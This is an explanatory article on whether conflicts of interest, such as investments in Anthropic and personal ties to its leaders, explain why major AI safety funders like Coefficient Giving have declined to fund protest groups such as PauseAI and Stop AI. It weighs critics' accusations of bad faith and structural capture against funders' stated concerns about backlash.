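# Conflicts of interest and AI safety funders' reluctance to pay for protest against AI companies

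## Who funds AI safety, who protests, and what a conflict of interest is

AI safety is research and advocacy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a vast scale, including human extinction. The frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models (here mainly Anthropic and OpenAI), do some of this work themselves. Much of the rest depends on donations, and a handful of donors give most of the money.

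Since 2023 a few small groups have protested over the same worry by marching, picketing company offices and going on hunger strike. The largest AI safety funder has not backed them, although it gives large sums to researchers and policy experts who fear the same outcome. Some of the big funders have had investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, or relatives or former colleagues at them, and critics say these ties explain the refusals. Funders and their defenders answer that the funders judged protest a poor use of money. Other observers attribute the refusals to reputation, party politics and outlook.

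In this dispute, protest means public, confrontational collective action against a company or government. It does not include research, lobbying or open letters, even when the same people do them.

### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and around 2010 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, set out to give most of it away. Their foundation is Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre at Stanford University, that instead of hiring grant staff for the foundation, the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to set up a separate project. According to GiveWell (2017), that project became an independent organisation in June 2017. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is now called Coefficient Giving.

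Staff at Coefficient Giving investigate an organisation and, if they like what they find, recommend a grant. A separate legal entity then awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities: donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor gives to charity over time), a public charity, an "action fund" with the legal form of a social welfare organisation, and the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures pays for most of what the staff recommend, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes their role there as "outsourced foundation staff".

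The people who advise on grants are formally separate from the people who pay for them, but the two groups overlap. Tuna chairs the boards of both the company that recommends grants and its sister research organisation, and Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, sit on both. A refusal can begin with a member of staff who never puts a group forward, with the chief executive, or with the couple whose money it is. This matters for any argument about motives, because these people do not all have the same ties, and an outsider who sees only that no grant was made cannot tell which of them decided.

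Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The clearest figure for AI safety comes from Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), which reports more than $580 million by November 2025, out of more than $4 billion for all causes, or roughly a seventh. That fraction can't be applied to the $7 billion, because the two totals probably count different things. Even giving at a rate of $2 billion a year would not raise the total from about $4 billion to $7 billion in ten months.

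Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a list of its donors that gives some idea of how much more Coefficient Giving provides than other funders. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both for October 2026. The first amount is about fifty times the second, a gap that is hard to put down to chance, although a single grantee doesn't represent the whole field.

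Coefficient Giving also advises donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. By November 2025 these donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendations, mostly to global health. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who chooses among its AI safety opportunities grant by grant. A group that the staff never recommend therefore gets no money from Good Ventures and doesn't appear on the lists that such donors see.

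The other funders are smaller or work differently. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and later invested in AI companies, provides much of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives and appoints other people to choose its grants. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. It published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It is also an exception to the general reluctance to fund protest. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists $200,000 for one protest group. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors and makes mostly small grants to people and projects that aim to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs its own funds.

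### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It calls for a binding international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It now has national groups in more than fifteen countries, which hold demonstrations, brief politicians and help people write to their representatives. In February 2026, about 300 people marched with PauseAI in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest up to then.

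All this has cost very little. In a fundraising appeal in mid-2026, PauseAI put its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000 and said its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year, according to its leader, Joseph Miller, and relied on the international organisation for that money until mid-2026. The UK chapter was still active in late November, when hundreds of people marched with it through London, according to Anadolu's Albanian-language report *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. But national chapters now have to raise their own funds, so the march is weak evidence that the central office found a donor.

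PauseAI US is a separate legal entity led by Holly Elmore, who previously did research on wild animal welfare. It wants the same treaty. It has protested outside the offices of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and it also lobbies. By its own count, it has started more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers. Elmore does not expect to get the treaty soon. The nearer-term aim is to widen the range of policies that politicians and the public are willing to discuss, so that milder safety rules become easier to pass.

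For 2025, PauseAI US planned to spend $260,000 on salaries, about $24,000 on operating costs and between $7,500 and $15,000 on events, for a total of just under $300,000. This is in line with its 2024 tax return, which shows revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000, according to Lucidodata's *PauseAI US*. Protests take up 5 percent of the budget or less. Volunteers bring their own placards, and grants pay the few people who organise the protests. In November 2024 the group had only enough money to pay them until the end of the year. It asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025 and raised $100,000. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the group had "no big funders".

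Set beside the funders' figures, these budgets are tiny. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood would cover PauseAI US for about 120 years. At $2 billion a year, Coefficient Giving gives away the group's annual budget roughly every eighty minutes. Whatever explains the refusals, a shortage of money does not. (Size is no argument for a grant either, of course: plenty of cheap projects deserve nothing.)

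Stop AI has an even smaller following and is much more confrontational. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal actions in PauseAI's name. It wants a permanent end to efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and it practises civil disobedience. In February 2025 police arrested three of its members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September Reichstadter was one of three people on hunger strike outside AI companies, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI is also hostile to much of the AI safety field. One of its protesters got on stage at a conference of effective altruists and called a trustee of Anthropic a murderer. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per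 dollar, and it supplied many of the AI safety field's donors and staff.

A fourth group, ControlAI, is often grouped with the other three but does not hold demonstrations. It runs advertising campaigns and persuades members of parliament to sign statements, so it is a lobbying organisation in the sense used here.

Outsiders tend to treat these groups as one, which annoys the groups. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's leadership of PauseAI US, citing attacks on people's character as a reason. Some commenters under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought the break was overdue, while others argued that a movement that believes companies are endangering everyone has to be able to say so about the people who run them. The protests have since spread. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers a nationwide protest in October that included a rally outside OpenAI's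 headquarters. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) describes a protest by about a hundred people outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices in November, on the day the company went public.

### Conflict, bias and bad faith

People arguing about the funders often make a stronger accusation than their evidence supports. A conflict of interest exists when someone has a private stake or loyalty that could sway a decision meant to serve another purpose, even if it has no effect. Bias means that the stake or loyalty changed the decision. Bad faith means knowingly deciding for the private interest while giving another reason.

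Suppose a town councillor owns a café on the main square. Some traders apply to hold a weekly street-food market in front of it, and the councillor votes no, saying the stalls would get in the way of fire engines.

The councillor has a conflict of interest as soon as the application arrives, and anyone can confirm it from the property register. Bias is harder to establish. Perhaps the stalls really would block the fire engines, and a councillor with no stake in the decision would also have voted no. Or perhaps the danger was slight, and the prospect of losing the lunch trade led the councillor to overestimate it. In that case the councillor is biased but sincere. Bad faith would mean the councillor knew the engines could get through and used them as an excuse.

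The vote looks the same in every version, so showing bias would require comparisons, such as with the councillor's votes on similar markets in other squares. Showing bad faith would require evidence of what the councillor believed at the time, which rarely surfaces without a leaked message or a confession. A conflict may even lead a councillor to vote against their own interest, if they are anxious about gossip and approve a market that should have been rejected.

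Grantmaking is more complicated because the person with the stake may not be the person who decides. Participants discussed this when PauseAI US (2024) took questions from possible donors, after the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nothing in its main round. They pointed to Tallinn's investments in AI companies. One thought that the people Tallinn appoints to choose grants might be "more biased in favor of industry than they realize", but expressly did not accuse them of bad faith. Another compared them to junior journalists who work out what their editors would rather not print, perhaps without being aware of it. A third disagreed about why Tallinn leaves the choice to others, and said that his reasons mostly have nothing to do with conflicts of interest. The participants agreed that Tallinn had these investments, but none identified a decision that would have been different without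 them.

### The backlash argument

The most familiar objection to paying for protest is that it hurts people who are already making headway. Scholars of social movements call it a negative radical flank effect when a movement's radicals set back its moderates. Legislators and officials have little time to tell one AI safety group from another. If they remember the group that blocked a door or shouted down a speaker, they will be warier of the researcher who asks for a meeting the week after. The issue can also become partisan, and people who could have been won over can harden their opposition. The danger is real. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after alleged threats from a man with links to Stop AI. According to Transformer, Stop AI denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies, while PauseAI US said it did not work with Stop AI. But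 PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before. Any funder of either group would have had to explain its support that week, and its other grantees might have faced questions too.

Radicals can also help moderates, because a request for safety testing sounds mild next to a demand for a full stop. Elmore's case for PauseAI US rests on this effect. The evidence is inconclusive. Michael Dickens, a private donor who has given to PauseAI US, reviewed the research on protest in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). Dickens became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations do good, but the better studies looked at nationwide protests, and there was no good evidence on small ones. The findings on disruptive protest were mixed. Most protests against AI companies have been small, which is the kind with the least evidence. Fear of backlash is therefore reasonable, more so about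 Stop AI than about a peaceful march.

A funder can sincerely believe the backlash argument and also have other reasons to refuse. Because the evidence is so thin, the decision depends heavily on judgment, which a private stake can bias without anyone noticing. If someone proved next year that peaceful marches help moderate groups, a funder whose only objection was backlash should start paying for marches. A funder who thinks the same money would do more good in a laboratory would still refuse, and so might one with shares in an AI company or a spouse on its staff.

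## The ties on record between funders and AI companies

Some people who fund AI safety have financial or family ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its executive director, is married to Anthropic's president. Most of the facts come from the funders and the companies, but their significance is disputed. The dates matter because some of these ties ended before anyone had picketed an AI company, and others are only now forming.

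### Gifts and investments

The oldest of the large financial ties is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years, that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but it came with a board seat. Karnofsky took the seat and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Good Ventures posted the same terms on its website.

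Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant at length, partly because it was much bigger than its other grants in the field. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it paid for. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. It hoped the partnership would give safety work more standing among AI researchers and open up careers for people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. The funder had therefore decided, six years before PauseAI existed, that working closely with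 a frontier company was a good way to make AI safer.

The announcement ended by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also listed the "informal relationships" between the two staffs among its reasons to expect good communication. It said its high opinion of OpenAI and DeepMind rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, but didn't specify which ones. OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before it went online.

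From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally left relationships out of its public grant write-ups, and it removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. There may therefore be more ties than the public record shows. If a later write-up mentions no friendships between grantmaker and grantee, that is not evidence that there were none.

Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. By then some of OpenAI's staff had similar worries. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which presented itself as an AI safety and research company.

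In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, the first large sale of shares in a young company. Tallinn was the lead investor, who normally negotiates the terms. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaking nonprofit. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in. It said it expected to focus on research for the time being, so at the time of these investments it was closer to a research laboratory than to the company that now sells Claude.

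Tallinn invested again in the next round, in 2022, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz among the investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He was becoming one of the biggest donors to effective altruism and AI safety. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic. After the exchange collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers, as Fortune (2025) reports. For a while, then, three of the largest funders of AI safety were shareholders in the same frontier company. Bankman-Fried's fortune was gone by the end of 2022, a few months before Meindertsma founded PauseAI, so it could not have affected any decision about the protest groups.

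Moskovitz was a shareholder in Anthropic and also served as an observer on its board, so he could attend meetings but not vote. Observers usually see much of what directors see, including plans the company keeps from the public. The New York Times gave no dates for this role.

The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper that they had transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether the shares went to Good Ventures or another organization. The transfer may not remove the conflict, since a higher share price still gives that nonprofit more to spend.

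Accounts disagree on when the transfer happened. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles information from other pages, puts it in November 2025 and says it covered a $500 million portion of the stake. Levine's date is more reliable because he speaks for the couple, and November may be when the news spread. The size of the stake is less certain. The New York Times says only that it would now be worth billions of dollars, and Longterm Wiki's estimates, which range from 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the company, are too far apart to be much use.

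Moskovitz and Tuna owned the shares themselves until early 2025, which was most of PauseAI's first two years. Any protest against Anthropic that Open Philanthropy paid for in that period would have targeted a company in which its main donors had invested.

Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who leaves the choice of grants to others, also helped found the Future of Life Institute. He therefore has links both to a fund that turned down PauseAI US in its main round and to an institute that gave the group money.

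### Marriages, board seats and job moves

The personal ties predate both OpenAI and Anthropic. Commenting on Karnofsky's departure from Open Philanthropy in 2024, Moskovitz thanked Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco some fourteen years earlier. There Karnofsky first met Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with whom he later founded Open Philanthropy. He was then running GiveWell, a small charity evaluator he had co-founded. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of GiveWell's early followers. In 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about his own donations (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

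Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Anthropic, by then a rival, announced its first big funding round. In April 2024 he left Open Philanthropy and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) said that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion on this point was a serious problem, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He had instead spent more than a year on a plan to spot dangerous AI capabilities early and commit companies to safeguards. By that account, he had probably stopped making many grants around the time PauseAI started, but he kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a while.

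Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. One commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people in the world who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell or give away all of her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He called his conflict of interest significant and said it "isn't going away", but added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him.

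In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff, and he later led the 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. His wife's role has grown too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists her as both president and chair of the board. She and the other six co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors.

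Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy while sitting on Anthropic's board. By the middle of 2024 he had resigned from the board, explaining that the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. Some observers thought he had given up the wrong job, because a director of Anthropic could do more for safety than a grantmaker whom Open Philanthropy could replace. Control of the seat was due to pass to Anthropic's trust that July anyway.

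Muehlhauser's tie was probably the closest to decisions about funding protest. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop AI development, so a funding request from it would most naturally have gone to the people who worked on AI policy. For roughly the first year of PauseAI's existence, Muehlhauser both led that work and sat on the board of one of the companies PauseAI wanted to stop. This does not show that he ever received such a request.

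Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a research team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles that guide it. When readers asked about the shares he would receive, he said he would accept them and the resulting conflict of interest for now. He needs the company's approval to publish on his work there, but can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He has written that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction.

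Carlsmith's job at Open Philanthropy was research, so his move is weak evidence about any particular grant, but it does show that people can move easily between the funder and the company. Karnofsky, who had worked at Carnegie after leaving Open Philanthropy, joined the company ten months before Carlsmith.

There are also many looser connections. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Three prominent people at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, have publicly promised to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Staff at Anthropic and the safety funders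 often know each other socially, and many of them got into AI through effective altruism.

Transformer's article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the site's primary funder and that Longview Philanthropy has given money to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell takes no money from frontier companies and currently takes none from their employees. The funding is a reason to be careful with Transformer's judgments about Coefficient Giving, but less so with its figures for conference registrations. However, the article includes Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests.

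### The listing and the money to come

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). Trading began on 19 November, with the company valued at about $1.5 trillion. A large part of that wealth may go to charity, and some of it to AI safety.

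Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Transformer estimated the potential value of these pledges in March 2026. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Forbes estimated that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of it. On those figures, each founder's stake was worth about $6.8 billion. Eighty percent of that is roughly $5.5 billion, so the seven pledges would total about $38 billion.

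The pledge has not changed since then, but its value has nearly tripled. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the founders' combined holdings at about $99 billion, based on the latest private share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. That implies total holdings of $140 billion, so each founder would keep about $4 billion on average after giving away the rest. It also implies that the seven founders together own a little over 9 percent of the company, compared with the 12.6 percent implied by the Forbes estimate. Either the Forbes estimate was too high or the sale of new shares has since reduced the founders' portion.

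Nobody can hold the founders to their pledges, which the filing describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. The total also depends on the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

A donor can give shares away and still control how they are voted. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have granted Dario Amodei the right to vote them and cannot revoke it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the agreements among the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's IPO filing.

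Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment. The company proposed in October to set aside 5 percent of its shares for the fund and has since put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. If the share price rises by a dollar, the fund gains about $850 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety by November 2025. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright, so it can give money to nonprofits or directly to people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It has not said whether that would rule out funding a group like PauseAI US, which both lobbies and protests.

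The employees may matter more to small AI safety groups than either the founders or the fund, because there are so many of them and each chooses where to give. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff and says that roughly half take part in its donation-matching scheme. Early employees could have gifts of up to half their equity matched three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares would bring charities $4 million. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their equity. At least one employee's pledge is legally binding, unlike the founders' pledges. The fund and the promises of founders and employees would together commit about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

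Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will probably go to global health and animal welfare, which effective altruists have long supported. Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI would get little of it, but the matching records needed to test this do not exist yet.

The new donors will need advice, and Coefficient Giving is one place they can get it. It invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Berger said in July that it might grow a lot, partly to spend faster, though he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". If Anthropic's employees become its clients, Coefficient Giving will be choosing grants for people whose wealth is largely in Anthropic shares. That will give it a tie to the company that does not depend on Moskovitz's old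 investment.

The money could also reach the organisations that check Anthropic's work. Karnofsky has said that employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review AI companies from outside. METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says it has been stricter than that in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.

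The OpenAI Foundation is tied directly to OpenAI through ownership and shared directors. It is the nonprofit that received Open Philanthropy's $30 million in 2017. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has owned 26 percent of OpenAI's business, a stake worth about $130 billion in early 2026, and it appoints the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that all but one of the directors sit on both boards.

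The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls technical solutions to AI resilience, without a timetable. Because it is legally a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, which in its case would be $6.5 billion. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, mostly for civic engagement, teaching people about AI and training workers.

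Some of the recipients are critics of OpenAI. PICO California, a network of religious and community organisations, received $450,000 even though it belongs to a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI has subpoenaed other members of the coalition as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. PICO's director said that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those the law sets for charities, and that PICO planned to stay in the coalition.

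## The critics' case that these ties explain the refusals

The OpenAI Foundation has given money to at least one group that campaigned against OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has not funded the groups that picket Anthropic, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, says this is because it serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore comes from effective altruism, as do many of the people she accuses. She organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group, until her campaign for a pause forced her to leave.

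### Elmore's account

Elmore's explanation has varied. In late 2024, while asking effective altruists to vote for her group in a donation contest, she wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she complained about people in the Bay Area and Washington who denied her grant applications because "protests aren't to their tastes". She did not name the funder in that complaint.

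Elmore went much further around the end of 2025 in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy. She said she now knew it had done so because "they serve Anthropic's interests". She accused them of lying to her and trying to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the subject. In a comment below the post, she added that Open Philanthropy had been evasive with her because "they want Anthropic to win".

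Elmore's first-hand evidence is that exchange in 2023, and it is thin. Because she took part, her account is some evidence that Open Philanthropy turned her down and that its reasons sounded bad. But she doesn't quote the reasons, name the person who gave them or explain how she learned what she says was the real one. She also seems to be describing a conversation about whether the funder would take up the idea of a pause at all, not a decision on a particular application. And bad reasons don't show that the funder was hiding its real one, since people also give them when they haven't thought very hard about a question.

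Elmore's three explanations are compatible, but they point to different motives. "Political reasons" could mean fear of offending a party, fear of looking radical in Washington, or loyalty to a company. Distaste for protest is a matter of outlook. Only the latest explanation mentions Anthropic. Perhaps she was being tactful in 2024, when she wanted votes. If she learned something new in 2025, she doesn't say what it was. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went to Anthropic that year, and *The moral critic of the AI industry* records her one-word verdict on Carlsmith's move, "Sellout". Such moves would make anyone more suspicious of an old conversation, but they are weak evidence of what a grantmaker was thinking two years earlier.

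Readers of her post raised other objections. One pointed out that a funder's reason for refusing a group might be anything from strong opposition to its work to a judgment that it falls just short of the funder's standard. Another thought the dispute depended on a few estimates, such as how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety work people can do inside the companies. Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental, because effective altruists assume that AI safety means being on good terms with the companies.

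She also wrote that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. This criticism holds whatever anyone's motives are. Refusing money can have the same effect. A group that stays small can't easily organise the nationwide marches for which the evidence is best, so it looks unpromising the next time it applies.

### The case for bad faith

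Critics can make a better case for bad faith from the public record than from Elmore's recollection. When she approached Open Philanthropy in 2023, its main donors owned shares in Anthropic, the head of its AI policy work sat on Anthropic's board, and its co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. A successful campaign for a pause would have stopped Anthropic from building more powerful models. Supporting the campaign would have cost almost nothing by the funder's standards. Open Philanthropy also could not easily dismiss the protesters' fears as silly, because it was the largest donor to work on the same danger. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates view the problem and how open they are to drastic measures. To Elmore, Open Philanthropy's part in that gap looks like loyalty to Anthropic.

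In October 2023, before Elmore published any of this, the funder's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it was wrong to think money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He said Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised in the same article (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that any returns from his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy. They had obvious reasons to say so, but Moskovitz and his wife did later move their stake to a nonprofit, which makes personal greed a poor explanation.

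Elmore's accusation doesn't depend on greed. Even a person with no shares might want Anthropic to win, because they think somebody will build very powerful AI and would rather it were a company founded by people who worry about the danger. Moskovitz told Politico that his goal in investing came from "the exact same place as our non-profit work". To someone who thinks this way, protecting Anthropic is much the same as reducing the danger, so refusing to pay for a picket outside its offices would not feel like a conflict of interest. They could be sincere and still be wrong because of their ties.

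To establish bad faith, Elmore would have to show that staff refused to fund a pause campaign they thought deserved support, or that they gave her reasons they did not believe. She asserts that they lied but offers no document or second witness.

### Capture without intent

Other critics make a structural argument that doesn't depend on anyone lying. The fullest version is an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, shortly after Transformer wrote about the fortunes that Anthropic's staff had promised to give away. The author borrows the name Moloch from the blogger Scott Alexander, who used it for traps in which people each act sensibly but together produce a result none of them wants. The author admits that the name fits loosely, because Alexander's traps involve competitors and effective altruists mostly cooperate. The author has in mind something closer to regulatory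 capture, in which an industry gains influence over the bodies meant to oversee it.

In the critics' account, effective altruists decide that AI safety is among the most important causes, and some of them take jobs at AI companies. A few of those companies, Anthropic above all, become enormously valuable and make their employees rich. Many of these employees want to give money away, and they turn to the advisers and recommendations that effective altruists provide for donors. Their money then goes to AI safety groups, including some that are supposed to check what the companies are doing.

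Groups are well placed to attract donations from Anthropic's employees if their work lets the company carry on as before, whether they test models under its own safety policy, do research that improves its products, or propose rules that treat its approach as legitimate. Groups whose work implies that Anthropic should slow down, stop or submit to outside authority will probably receive much less, and PauseAI is the author's first example. "Nobody needs to make a phone call," the author writes, because the donors read the same things, know the same people, own the same shares and consult the same advisers. The advisers are good at concentrating money on what they think is best, which is usually a strength, but any blind spot they share with the donors affects a great deal of money at once.

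The author also expects people who join Anthropic because of AI safety to gradually come to understand safety partly as the company does, and to experience this as learning, since their colleagues, friends and the groups they fund all share that understanding. In global health, people can discover mistakes by measuring results, such as how many malaria nets a charity has handed out. Donors can't measure how many AI catastrophes a grant prevented, so they have to rely on experts, many of whom work at the companies or at groups with the same donors.

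The author uses the drug industry to explain why good intentions are not enough. If a drug company pays the institute that evaluates its drugs, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work. This is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. Likewise, when drug companies pay for doctors' continuing education, the courses tilt towards their products without anyone having to lie.

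This comparison suits groups that test Anthropic's models better than it suits PauseAI, which is more like a patients' campaign to take a drug off the market. Nobody expects the manufacturer to fund such a campaign, but a problem arises when most other potential funders own shares in the manufacturer or take advice from people who do. The structural argument therefore depends on how few people control the money. Smith partly supports this argument by describing Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of two main channels expected for the new philanthropy.

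The author considered the step from many individual preferences to capture the weakest in the argument, since people who fund what they believe in have not obviously been captured by anybody. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, and some may give to groups like PauseAI, though the author thought rough agreement among them would be enough for the argument to hold. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, might also provide enough money to dilute the employees' influence. The author did not know what conflict-of-interest rules Coefficient Giving had, and presented the essay as a concern to investigate, with predictions that readers could check within five years.

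One commenter added that the selection begins at hiring, because many people who join Anthropic already believe in its approach. This makes employees less likely to donate to PauseAI, but it also weakens the claim that their wealth is the cause. Someone who thought in 2020 that careful people should build powerful AI would probably have turned down PauseAI before owning any shares. Another commenter objected that the essay is too lenient toward Anthropic, since incentives had not forced the company to do anything.

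The dates make it hard for the essay to explain past refusals. Elmore got her answer from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but many Anthropic employees can't donate most of their shares until spring 2027. To explain those refusals, the argument has to rely on Moskovitz's stake and the personal ties among the staff instead of the employees' wealth. It still works reasonably well, because a grantmaker whose friends and advisers nearly all think protest is a mistake may never take a proposal for it seriously. But one couple and the staff they relied on made the decision at that time, so it is much harder to say that nobody chose the outcome.

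### Brakes, lobbying and Karnofsky's shares

A blunter version of the structural argument came up when the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for AI safety legislation, appealed for money to avoid closing. One participant in the discussion argued that most big funders have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, and that this biases them towards work that won't slow AI down. The participant concluded that the better a group is at slowing AI down, the harder it will find it to raise money. The participant was not confident that this explained the Center's difficulties, and praised Jaan Tallinn for funding groups that want to slow AI down, including the Center, despite his early investment in Anthropic. Another participant suspected that press coverage had made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors.

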